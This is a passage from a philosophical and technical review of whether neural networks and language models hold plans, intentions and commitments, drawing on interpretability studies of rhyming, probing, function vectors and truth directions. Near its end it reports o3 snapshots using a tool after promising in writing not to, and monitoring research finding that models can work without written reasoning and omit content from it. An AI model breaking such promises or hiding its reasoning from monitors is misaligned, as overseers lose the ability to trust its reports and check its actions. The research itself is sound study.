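The existing evidence from Sokoban favours a plan over a prediction of the agent's moves. The paths represented in the network grow backward from targets, disappear when they meet walls, and compete before the agent moves, which makes sense if the network is searching for a route that works. A prediction would need to represent only the route the agent was going to take, including its mistakes.

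The chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used can't show whether Leela represents the best line or the line it is going to play, because Leela solved every puzzle and so began to play the best line in each. The puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected are more informative, because in them Leela's activations represent the continuation of a move that it does not make. Those activations therefore cannot simply be predictions of its own play.

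## Do language models hold plans before they write?

Rhyming couplets let researchers test for plans in a language model without a game board, because the first line restricts how the second can end before the model starts writing it. If the model picks the last word early and writes the rest of the line to reach it, the activations should represent that word before the model writes it, and changing that representation should change the line.

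### The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan, and expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

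The researchers used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse auto-encoder and lists the features active in part of a network's computation. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same edits at other tokens did not change the ending. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", which leads into the comparison with a rabbit, so they affected the middle of the line as well as its end.

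Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases. However, features for a planned word appeared in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model does not always plan.

The natural formula is

I(the second line ends in "rabbit").

The state has definite content, is about a word several tokens ahead, and helps cause the model to write that word. "Habit" was also active, but whether a second candidate that remains active rules out commitment is a separate question.

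### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into forward planning, in which the model forms an early representation of a later word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

Their method needs no transcoder. To move a couplet from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they computed

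v = 1.5 × (average activation for first lines ending in "-ight" − average activation for first lines ending in "-ing"),

using 85 lines for each rhyme, and added v at a single token at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They measured forward planning by how often the second line ended in the new rhyme. In nearly all the models, this happened about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. To measure backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a last word. If the model had written "Soaring above bathed in a golden" to lead to "light", it should still tend to supply "light" with no rhyme left to match. Unsteered lines led to their original rhyme more often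 than chance in every model, and steered lines led to the new rhyme at a similar rate.

Maar and colleagues also used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" at the end of the question made "an" less common and "a" more common, before the model reached the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters, though weaker in small models.

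The forward measure is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in every model. Steering there may just change which sound the model represents that line as ending in, much like editing the maze network's representation of where the cheese is. A model that improvised would then match the new sound when it reached the end of the second line. The test with the deleted first line is better because it checks whether the middle of the second line suited the rhyme. But words such as "light" and "night" share a theme as well as a sound, so the steering could have changed the subject of the line.

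### Does the middle of the line prepare for the end?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a stricter test to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required one internal state to cause both the later word and earlier words that make it fit.

In the simplest task, the correct completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing such features made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five helped the models on examples they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can get the more common article right without planning.

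An "accountant" feature could also raise the probability of "an" directly, merely because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the planning features evidently worked largely through other features, including ones for choosing the article.

Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that models plan ahead when writing couplets. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. But the words written after this change were no better than the original words at leading to the new rhyme. The models mostly wrote the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then attended to the end of the first line when the second was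 nearly finished. A few features did prepare for short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

These results seem to conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models, but the difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and its steering in place, so the model could still get the rhyme from it whatever the middle of the second line contained. That could hide slight preparation that would show once the first line was removed. It is therefore plausible that models with one billion or more parameters plan weakly, by tending slightly towards lines that suit the rhyme. There is much less evidence that small models choose a particular word in advance and build a line around it.

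Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning emerges late because it is hard to learn and ordinary training does little to reward it. When a model is trained to predict human text, it continues from the correct "an" even if it would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on the model's own text might encourage planning, because the model would have to continue from its own mistakes. Williams thought this kind of training could give a state a directive function.

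### A rhyme that the model stores but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families, comparing what probes could read at the line break with what the models used there. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line.

They then copied activations from a run with a different first line, for example one that ended in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activations from every layer at one position.

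| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information stored at the line break. The other models stored it there but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not use the line break this way. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, so their exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

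In Gemma-3-27B, the transfer of rhyme information was traced to five attention heads that carry it from the last word of a line to the line break. Changing only what these heads passed along that route switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole activation vector at the best single layer. This explains how rhyme information reaches the line break, but it doesn't show whether the model has chosen a word, because a record of the sound that the next line must match would give the same result.

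### Where models improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning for a later token if it promotes that token and if suppressing it early has three effects:

- The next token changes.
- At least one token between the next one and the planned one changes.
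- The planned token disappears from the output.

No feature passed the test. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the word, where cues about sound and compulsion came together. So two models can complete the same couplet with a rhyme even if only one of them planned it and the other improvised.

On short programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B both planned ahead and improvised, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 because Python counts from 0. A feature promoting "1" was active well before the model wrote the number. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule.

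The feature may represent the request rather than a plan, since the task asked for the second item. Another of their examples is more doubtful. The model wrote a formula containing "n+2", and they traced its plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the task description. The model is unlikely to have chosen a formula by then, and the feature could have influenced the later "2" without representing it.

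Nainani and colleagues excluded some doubtful cases by labeling a result "can't say" if the later token already appeared in the prompt or if suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense. They also compared the model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved the tasks that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning, so the extra training seems to have refined an existing ability.

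### What the prompt's activations predict

A plan for a whole answer would have to reach much further than a line of verse. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations a model has when it finishes reading a prompt. The probes predicted six features of the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that would appear in a story
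- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

All six predictions were better than chance, and the probes still worked, though less accurately, on other datasets for the same task. Within a model family, predictions were better for larger models. Dong and colleagues tracked accuracy through the response in two tasks, and found that it was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. The probes also predicted response length far better than the models did when prompted to estimate it.

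Dong and colleagues call this planning, but leave open whether the states they read influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, although the model needs no plan to produce them. Similarly, a probe could predict a long answer by recognizing a question that calls for one. The problem is especially clear for the fifth feature on the list, because a probe that predicts an incorrect answer has probably detected a hard question rather than an intention to be wrong.

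An intervention would give better evidence. If researchers edited the state that predicts a story's animal, changing "owl" to "rabbit", and the model then wrote a story that led up to a rabbit, the state would look much more like a plan. They would still have to check that the edit had not changed how the model interpreted the prompt.

Other probing studies found a much shorter planning horizon. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one task, a model had to work out whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a list. A probe for the final answer was right about half the time, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and over 90 per cent of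 the time after that.

On easier questions, Xu and colleagues could sometimes read a rough signal of the answer early on, which fits what Dong and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly proceed step by step without a precise overall plan. The counting result does not quite show this, because a person who decides to count the digits has a plan but does not know whether the total will be even. A probe would have to be trained to detect the procedure instead of the answer to find such a plan.

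### Function vectors and the format of the question

A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, so it is a natural place to look for a procedure. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same task are nearly at right angles when they come from different formats. This is evidence against a single intention that stays the same across formats. If each vector were the sum of a large shared part for "give the opposite" and a smaller part for the format, the vectors would point in similar directions.

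Opiełka and colleagues showed the consequences in a steering experiment. They wrote prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. One prompt ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. They then added a vector for opposites, taken from one of three formats. They also tried their concept vectors, which come from heads chosen because they respond similarly to the same concept in every format. The table lists the token whose probability rose most.

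| Format the vector came from | With a function vector | With a concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open question in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open question in French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector encoded the language or layout of its source as well as the task. The concept vector transferred much better, but concept vectors generally had smaller effects and did very little without examples in the prompt. The two kinds of vector also come from different parts of the network. In all four models tested, their five highest-ranked attention heads did not overlap.

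The formula

I(answer with the opposite)

needs a state whose content stays the same and which controls the answer. Concept vectors have the more stable content, while function vectors usually have more control. One could describe each function vector as a narrower intention, such as answering with the opposite in French. But then the model has several intentions where a person would seem to have one, and nothing in the function vectors themselves explains what they have in common.

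Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, uses the word "intention" much more broadly, for everything a model has available just before it writes:

I = (h, KV, R, c).

Here h is the current activations, KV the stored results from earlier text, R any retrieved documents or tool outputs, and c control signals such as confidence estimates. This I is a whole state, not an operator, and has no specified content p, so it does not make any particular formula I p true. Every model has an intention in this sense whenever it is about to write, even if it has planned nothing.

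Vera uses uncertainty about the next token to measure how settled an intention is. On 200 school mathematics problems, letting Mistral-7B write out its reasoning lowered this uncertainty from 1.42 to 0.37 bits and raised accuracy from 5.5 to 53 per cent. But a model can put nearly all its probability on "First" as the next word without having any plan for the rest of the solution. The measure also only weakly predicted which individual problems the model would get right.

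### Plans or useful information?

Another interpretation of all these experiments is that the activations only carry information that later tokens can use. Ma and Rui raise this possibility for their own probes. If the line break attends strongly to the rhyming word, the activations at the line break will contain the rhyme even if the model never uses it from there. Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways such information could arise. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the next token also happens to help later.

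Neither has to be a plan. A model could pre-cache the sound of "grab it" for use at the end of the next line without having chosen how that line will end. This would explain most of the rhyme results in Qwen and Llama, and perhaps the results at the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

It explains the couplet in Claude less well. The inserted "green" was unrelated to the sound of the first line, yet the model wrote a line that led up to it. Those features seem to represent the coming word and affect how the model reaches it. The articles in the question-answering tasks are similar evidence over a much shorter distance.

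Even so, the features might express a prediction, since a reader who expects a line to end in "rabbit" will also expect earlier words that suit a rabbit. The formula

B(the second line will end in "rabbit")

therefore fits the experiments about as well as the one with I. A test like the blocked route in Sokoban could separate them. If a researcher forced an awkward word into the middle of the line, a prediction of "rabbit" should change, whereas an intention should make the model look for another way to reach it.

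## Is there a commitment where no goal is stored?

The Sokoban paths and the couplet experiments left commitment more in doubt than any other feature of intention. Commitment is especially hard to find in a language model, which has no dedicated place to store a goal and computes new activations at every token.

### Turning the definition into a test

For Cohen and Levesque, an agent drops a persistent goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. For Bratman, an intention also rules out incompatible options. Carruthers, in *The Will*, describes intentions as self-sustaining and fairly robust against temptation, even though they are "cold", involving no feeling of their own. Together these claims give four trials for the robot with the parcel.

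| Trial | What the researcher does | What a committed robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Puts a charging socket beside the route | Drives past it, if its battery will last |
| Incompatible option | Offers it another errand at the same hour | Turns the errand down |
| Success | Has a person carry the parcel into the room | Stops trying to deliver it |
| Impossibility | Bricks up the only door while the robot watches | Gives up |

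The last two trials matter as much as the others because a robot whose wheels have jammed in forward gear will also ignore sockets and errands, but it will keep driving after the parcel has arrived.

However, a robot with no commitment could also pass all four. It might work out the best action afresh every second and find that delivering the parcel is always best until the parcel arrives or the door is bricked up. It would then behave correctly throughout without ever having settled on a course of action.

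The difference shows when two options are equally good. Suppose the room has two equally good doors, and the robot has set off for the left one. A researcher nudges it slightly to the right, so the right door is now a few centimetres closer. The robot that starts afresh every second turns right, while a committed robot carries on to the left door, because it has already chosen and the change is too small to make it reconsider. The committed robot's behaviour depends on its earlier choice as well as its present situation, and a researcher has to find this dependence inside a network.

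### Why a language model is a hard case

When a language model processes a new token, it can read the cached activations of earlier tokens but cannot change them. The text and the weights determine everything in the cache, so deleting it and rerunning the model on the same text produces the same activations, apart from rounding.

Two runs of the same model on the same text are in the same state, so they cannot have different hidden plans, the way two people who say the same words can privately plan to use different doors. The runs can diverge only when the software draws different tokens, and those tokens are then part of the text.

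This does not rule out commitment, since a text can determine a choice without stating it. For example, a first line about a carrot may lead the model to choose "rabbit" every time. If the model still has the same goal a hundred tokens later, it may have worked it out again from the prompt, like the robot that starts afresh every second. It may also have read the goal from activations it computed earlier, or written the goal in its output and be using that text.

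### An agent with commitment built in

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, describe a simulated robot whose intentions are patterns of activity that keep themselves going. The robot drives among tall buckets of paint and small cubes that serve as canvases, and its task is to give a canvas a particular colour. Its controller is made up of fields, each a population of neurons spread along a dimension such as colour or position. The activation u at place x changes according to

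τ u̇(x, t) = −u(x, t) + h + Σ sᵢ(x, t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′.

Here τ sets how slowly activation changes, h is a negative resting level, and the sᵢ are inputs from sensors or other fields. The function σ is near 0 for activation well below a threshold and near 1 well above it. The weight ω is positive between close neighbours and negative between distant places, so an active group of neurons sustains its own activity and suppresses activity farther away.

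An example with one node and made-up numbers shows how this can produce commitment. The node has a resting level of −5 and a threshold of 0, and it adds 8 to its own activation whenever it is active.

| Moment | Input | Activation settles at | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything happens | 0 | −5 | No |
| A cue arrives | 6 | −5 + 6 + 8 = 9 | Yes |
| The cue disappears | 0 | −5 + 8 = 3 | Yes |
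| Another node inhibits it | −4 | −5 − 4 = −9 | No |
| The inhibition ends | 0 | −5 | No |

The input is 0 before the cue, between the cue and the inhibition, and after the inhibition, but the node is active only in the second of these periods. Its state depends on what happened earlier, as the committed robot's choice of door did. In the full controller, some intentions also need steady input from a higher-level intention and end when that input stops.

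Tekülve and Schöner's model also includes a mechanism for ending intentions. An intention sends a prediction of the desired result to a field that compares it with what the robot perceives. A match activates a "condition of satisfaction" node, which shuts the intention off. A "condition of dissatisfaction" node shuts it off if no match comes in time, or if the robot detects a mismatch. This second way of ending is looser than Cohen and Levesque's, because a robot can fail to remember where a canvas is without concluding that there isn't one.

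In one simulation, the robot remembers where a yellow bucket is, drives there and picks up paint. It then tries to recall a canvas of the right colour but fails, because it has never seen one. The intention to recall ends and the robot starts exploring. The first object it finds in that colour is a bucket, so it explores again until it finds a canvas, and paints it. The intention to paint stays active through both failures while the robot changes its means, much as Bratman's account requires.

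The robot has one fixed desire, so nothing in the simulation competes with that desire. Its designers also chose the connections and what they stand for, so the robot is not evidence that a trained network works this way. But it shows that commitment doesn't require a stored sentence or a data structure labelled "goal". The Sokoban network, which carries its memory from move to move, is more likely than a language model to have such self-sustaining activity.

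### Does a rejected rhyme count against commitment?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the end of the line about the carrot, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. In the interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams treats this as a problem for commitment, because an intention is supposed to settle on one option. Several candidate words are active together, and all seem to influence both the middle of the line and its last word.

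Williams imagines running the model ten times and getting "rabbit" in seven runs and another word in the rest. The features would then bias the model toward "rabbit" without committing it to that word. He allows that researchers may yet find some other state that does commit the model to a word. But he suspects that the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output may be enough for their tasks.

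Friedman and Duede, drawing on work by the philosopher Paul, reply that people also often choose a way of carrying out plan A that leaves plan B open. Someone walking to a restaurant that may be full might take the street with a second restaurant on it. The second restaurant then affects the route, although the person firmly intends to eat at the first. Friedman and Duede do not insist that this is the right description of Claude, but they argue that the influence of a rejected word cannot settle the matter on its own.

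They are right that influence alone is compatible with commitment. But a fallback, unlike a rival, takes over only when the first choice is no longer suitable. The walker goes to the second restaurant if the first is full, but a person who goes there on three out of ten evenings when the first has free tables was never committed to the first. Researchers could test rhymes the same way, by collecting the runs that end in "habit" and checking whether an earlier word had already made "rabbit" awkward. If the line had reached "a powerful", switching to "habit" would be sensible use of a fallback. If "rabbit" still fitted, Williams's description would be the better one.

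Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, but the result cannot show whether the model had already settled on "rabbit". Another word would take over either way, as a fallback if the model had settled and as a rival if it had not. Keshet's objection to random sampling does not answer the question either, because a model that had settled on a word could still have a small chance of producing another.

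### A useless key as a distraction

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a distraction trial with readings of a model's activations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time. Some grids contained a key.

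| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

In the grids with a key but no door, 75 per cent of the model's wasted moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association.

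This is a mild lapse. The model nearly always went on to the goal, so it had not swapped one goal for the other. Similarly, a courier who stops to look in a shop window and then delivers the parcel was still committed to delivering it. When both paths are equally short, preferring the one with the key is not a lapse, though the lower success rate suggests that the key did some harm.

Some apparent lapses may also be mistakes about the layout. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The reconstructed map was blurry, but it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. That figure probably overstates how many wrong moves came from a mistaken map, because shifting the goal by a square or two makes some bad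 moves look good by chance. Still, a researcher who sees an agent turn away from its goal should check where the agent takes the goal to be before concluding that it has given up.

They then tried to read the next ten moves from the activations, once before the model reasoned and once after.

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
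| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to read and the longer route harder to read. The accuracy of the reconstructed map also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. If the model held its goal in one lasting state, one might expect the goal's position to stay readable until the move. But a fading signal does not mean that the model has lost the goal, because it can still refer back to the grid in the prompt.

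The interventions fit this explanation. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. The model may therefore be looking up the goal afresh each time. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and edits spread over several positions might reveal a more lasting state.

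### Goal drift and the moment of settling

Goal drift is the gradual weakening or replacement of a goal over a long task. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, say that language models routinely abandon commitments without explanation. They support their general case with a calculation: a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete 30 steps without an error in only

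0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

of its attempts. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. More importantly, it concerns errors, and an agent can make a mistake at step 12 while pursuing the same goal as at step 1. Lawton and colleagues do not measure how often a model actually drops its goal.

To measure this properly, researchers would repeat the same temptation at different points in a task. They could offer the robot the same charging socket after ten, a hundred and a thousand steps, with the same battery level, and ask it each time what its task is. If it takes the socket more often as the task goes on but still names the delivery correctly, its commitment has weakened. If it can no longer name the delivery, it has forgotten. The useless key is a distraction of this kind, but its task is too short to show whether the distraction becomes more tempting over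 time.

Drift also presupposes that the model had settled on something, and it is hard to tell when that happens. The readings before and after reasoning suggest that GPT-OSS-20B often had not fixed its next move when it began to reason. In the digit-counting task that Xu and colleagues studied, the answer became readable only after the last digit. Repeating such readings at every sentence would show when a choice stops changing, but testing whether it had become hard to change would also require editing the model's state.

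Vera separates changes in a model's internal state from the reliability of the written answer it commits to. When three models reasoned before answering, all three did better on school mathematics problems and worse on a science benchmark. Long deliberation therefore does not guarantee a better choice, and it need not produce a firmer one.

### Where could the commitment be?

One candidate is a momentary state, such as the "rabbit" features at the line break. Because commitment depends on what happens later, such a state could be at most the start of a commitment unless later states keep its content and prevent alternatives from replacing it.

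A stable pattern over a whole run fits the definition better. The active neurons can differ from token to token, as long as the model keeps returning to the same goal after disturbances and stops pursuing it once it is achieved or out of reach. But a model that works out its goal from the prompt at each token can also behave this way, so to count as commitment, the pattern has to depend partly on the model's own earlier choice.

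The remaining possibility is that the goal is stored outside the activations, in written notes or a separate store. Lawton and colleagues built a program that keeps a language model's beliefs, current intention and library of plans in separate data structures. The program turns a user's question into an intention with a success condition, usually that the store contains a value named "final_answer". The model writes a plan and carries it out, while other parts of the program check each step. If a check fails, the program makes a new plan for the same intention. It stops when it meets the condition or reaches its cycle limit.

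This is old-fashioned commitment, and anyone can read it from the store. But the condition for success can be too easy to meet. In one run, the model had to work out how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at marathon pace. It looked up the speed of light instead and gave a final answer of about 0.0004 hours, when the expected answer was 17 thousand. A check that only looks for a final answer would count that intention as achieved.

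With the small model Qwen3-8B, the program answered 9.4 per cent of 53 test questions in a single pass and 13.2 per cent with three attempts. Both figures come from the full program, so we cannot tell from them whether storing the intention made the model more persistent. If the persistence does come from the store, the formula I p is true of the whole program, but the activations of Qwen3-8B do not make it true.

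An ordinary model's written reasoning could serve the same purpose less formally, but only if the model acts on what it wrote. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues tested often used a tool after promising in writing not to, even though the promise was still in the text.

Notes don't have to mention every commitment either. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute on its tests of new models, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), covers monitors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition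 student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests of mathematics and instruction-following show that a model can now do a good deal of work between one written word and the next. They do not show that models hide their goals, but a goal could form and guide that work without appearing in the written reasoning. Its absence there is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no goal.

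### An experiment that would decide

Suppose a language model steers the robot by writing one move at a time. Two doors are equally good, and the first ten moves are the same for both. The model begins by writing a note that it will use the left door. Researchers have already found a state that predicts which door the model will use, and editing that state changes which door it uses. After five moves, they make one of three changes and then let the model continue without further intervention. The table gives the door the model should use after each change.

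| What the researchers change to "right" | If the latest state carries the commitment forward | If a pattern across the run carries it | If the note carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state at the latest move only | Right | Left | Left |
| The state at every move since the note | Right | Right | Left |
| The note only, with the activations for the moves left as they were | Left | Left | Right |

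The first moves towards the two doors need to be the same. If they differed, a single edit would change what the model wrote, and the new text could then keep it moving towards the other door. The result could also be mixed, because a model might use its note instead when its activations change. Similarly, when Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention heads that carried a sub-goal, other heads could still pass it on.

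A lasting switch would still not be enough, because a mechanism stuck in one position also lasts. After each change, the researchers would have to lock the door the model is now heading for and check whether it goes to the other one. In separate runs, they would have someone else deliver the parcel and check whether the model stops. If the model passes these tests and its choice follows the activations, then I p can be true of the network because of its internal activity. If its choice follows only the note, the intention belongs to the network and its text together, and deleting that line of text would end it.

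## Can inconsistent beliefs satisfy the axioms for belief?

Tests of commitment assume that a network's beliefs are stable enough to determine when a goal is achieved or out of reach. Suppose the robot's network believes both that the door is shut and that it is not. This breaks axiom D, which rules out believing a sentence and its negation, so strictly speaking, inconsistent beliefs cannot satisfy the axioms. If the network also satisfies K and believes every valid sentence, it believes everything, including sentences unrelated to the door. It is less clear how often trained networks have contradictory beliefs, and how much of the logic still applies when they do.

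An apparent contradiction can have three sources, and only conflicting states violate D.

| Source | What happens in the robot | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A bad probe | The network represents the door as shut, but the probe responds to something else, such as how often "door" and "shut" occur together | Train the probe on more varied sentences and see whether the contradiction disappears |
| Output at odds with the state | The network represents the door as shut but writes that it is open | Compare the text with a probe that also works on negated sentences |
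| Conflicting states | One state represents the door as shut, another represents it as open, and both affect what the robot does | Edit each state separately and see which behaviour changes |

### Negation and axiom D

The best-known evidence of contradictory beliefs is now mostly of historical interest. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe for LLaMA 30b. They trained it on true and false affirmative sentences and tested it on a new topic, scientific facts, where it was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. On negations of such sentences it was right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that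 merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that this might be the close association between names such as "Beijing" and "China". A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can't rely on that association. They took a direction from sentences about cities and their negations, and added it to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the end of false sentences about Spanish vocabulary. The effect was 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false sentences just like true ones. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true sentences had an effect of 0.97. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of truth that covers more than one topic.

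Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions in activation space. They approximate the activations for a sentence as

a ≈ μ + τg + τnh.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction g points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while h reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe that compares average activations for true and false affirmative sentences learns g + h. Apart from a constant, its score on a negated sentence is then

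(g + h) · τ(g − h) = τ(|g|² − |h|²).

If h is longer than g, the probe ranks negated sentences backwards, even though g separates them correctly. A classifier based on g was about 94 per cent accurate on unseen topics. It did equally well on 104 clear lies and honest replies that a model gave in role-played scenes, such as selling a house with termites.

The balance between the two directions changes across the network's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, h explained about 38 per cent and g about 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers g explained more than h. Accordingly, probes trained on affirmative sentences ranked negated ones almost perfectly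 backwards in layers 4 to 10, but generalized well to them in later layers. The two-direction picture therefore seems to apply only to a stage of processing.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blamed the models more than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes passed on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To pass, a probe only had to rank true sentences above false ones more often than chance. Bao and colleagues also read only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they read layer 12, where g and h are about equally strong, so a later layer might have done better.

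These results give little reason to think that larger models have contradictory beliefs about simple facts. A model also doesn't have conflicting beliefs when an early layer ranks "Beijing is not in China" as true and a later layer ranks it as false, unless the early state affects behaviour on its own.

### When answers and internal states disagree

Models look much less consistent when judged by their answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with their answers to the negated versions. The models changed their answer only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of the time and otherwise repeated their original answer. This is like answering "France" both when asked which country Paris is in and when asked to name a country it is not in.

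Sensitivity to wording does not fully explain such results. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared answers about a claim with answers about its complement, and answers to paraphrases with each other. In every model tested, the mismatch was larger between complements than between paraphrases, although about three quarters of the complement pairs from Qwen and Llama matched exactly when evidence was provided. Explicit negation increased the mismatch for those two models but reduced it for Gemma, so trouble with the word "not" can't be the whole cause.

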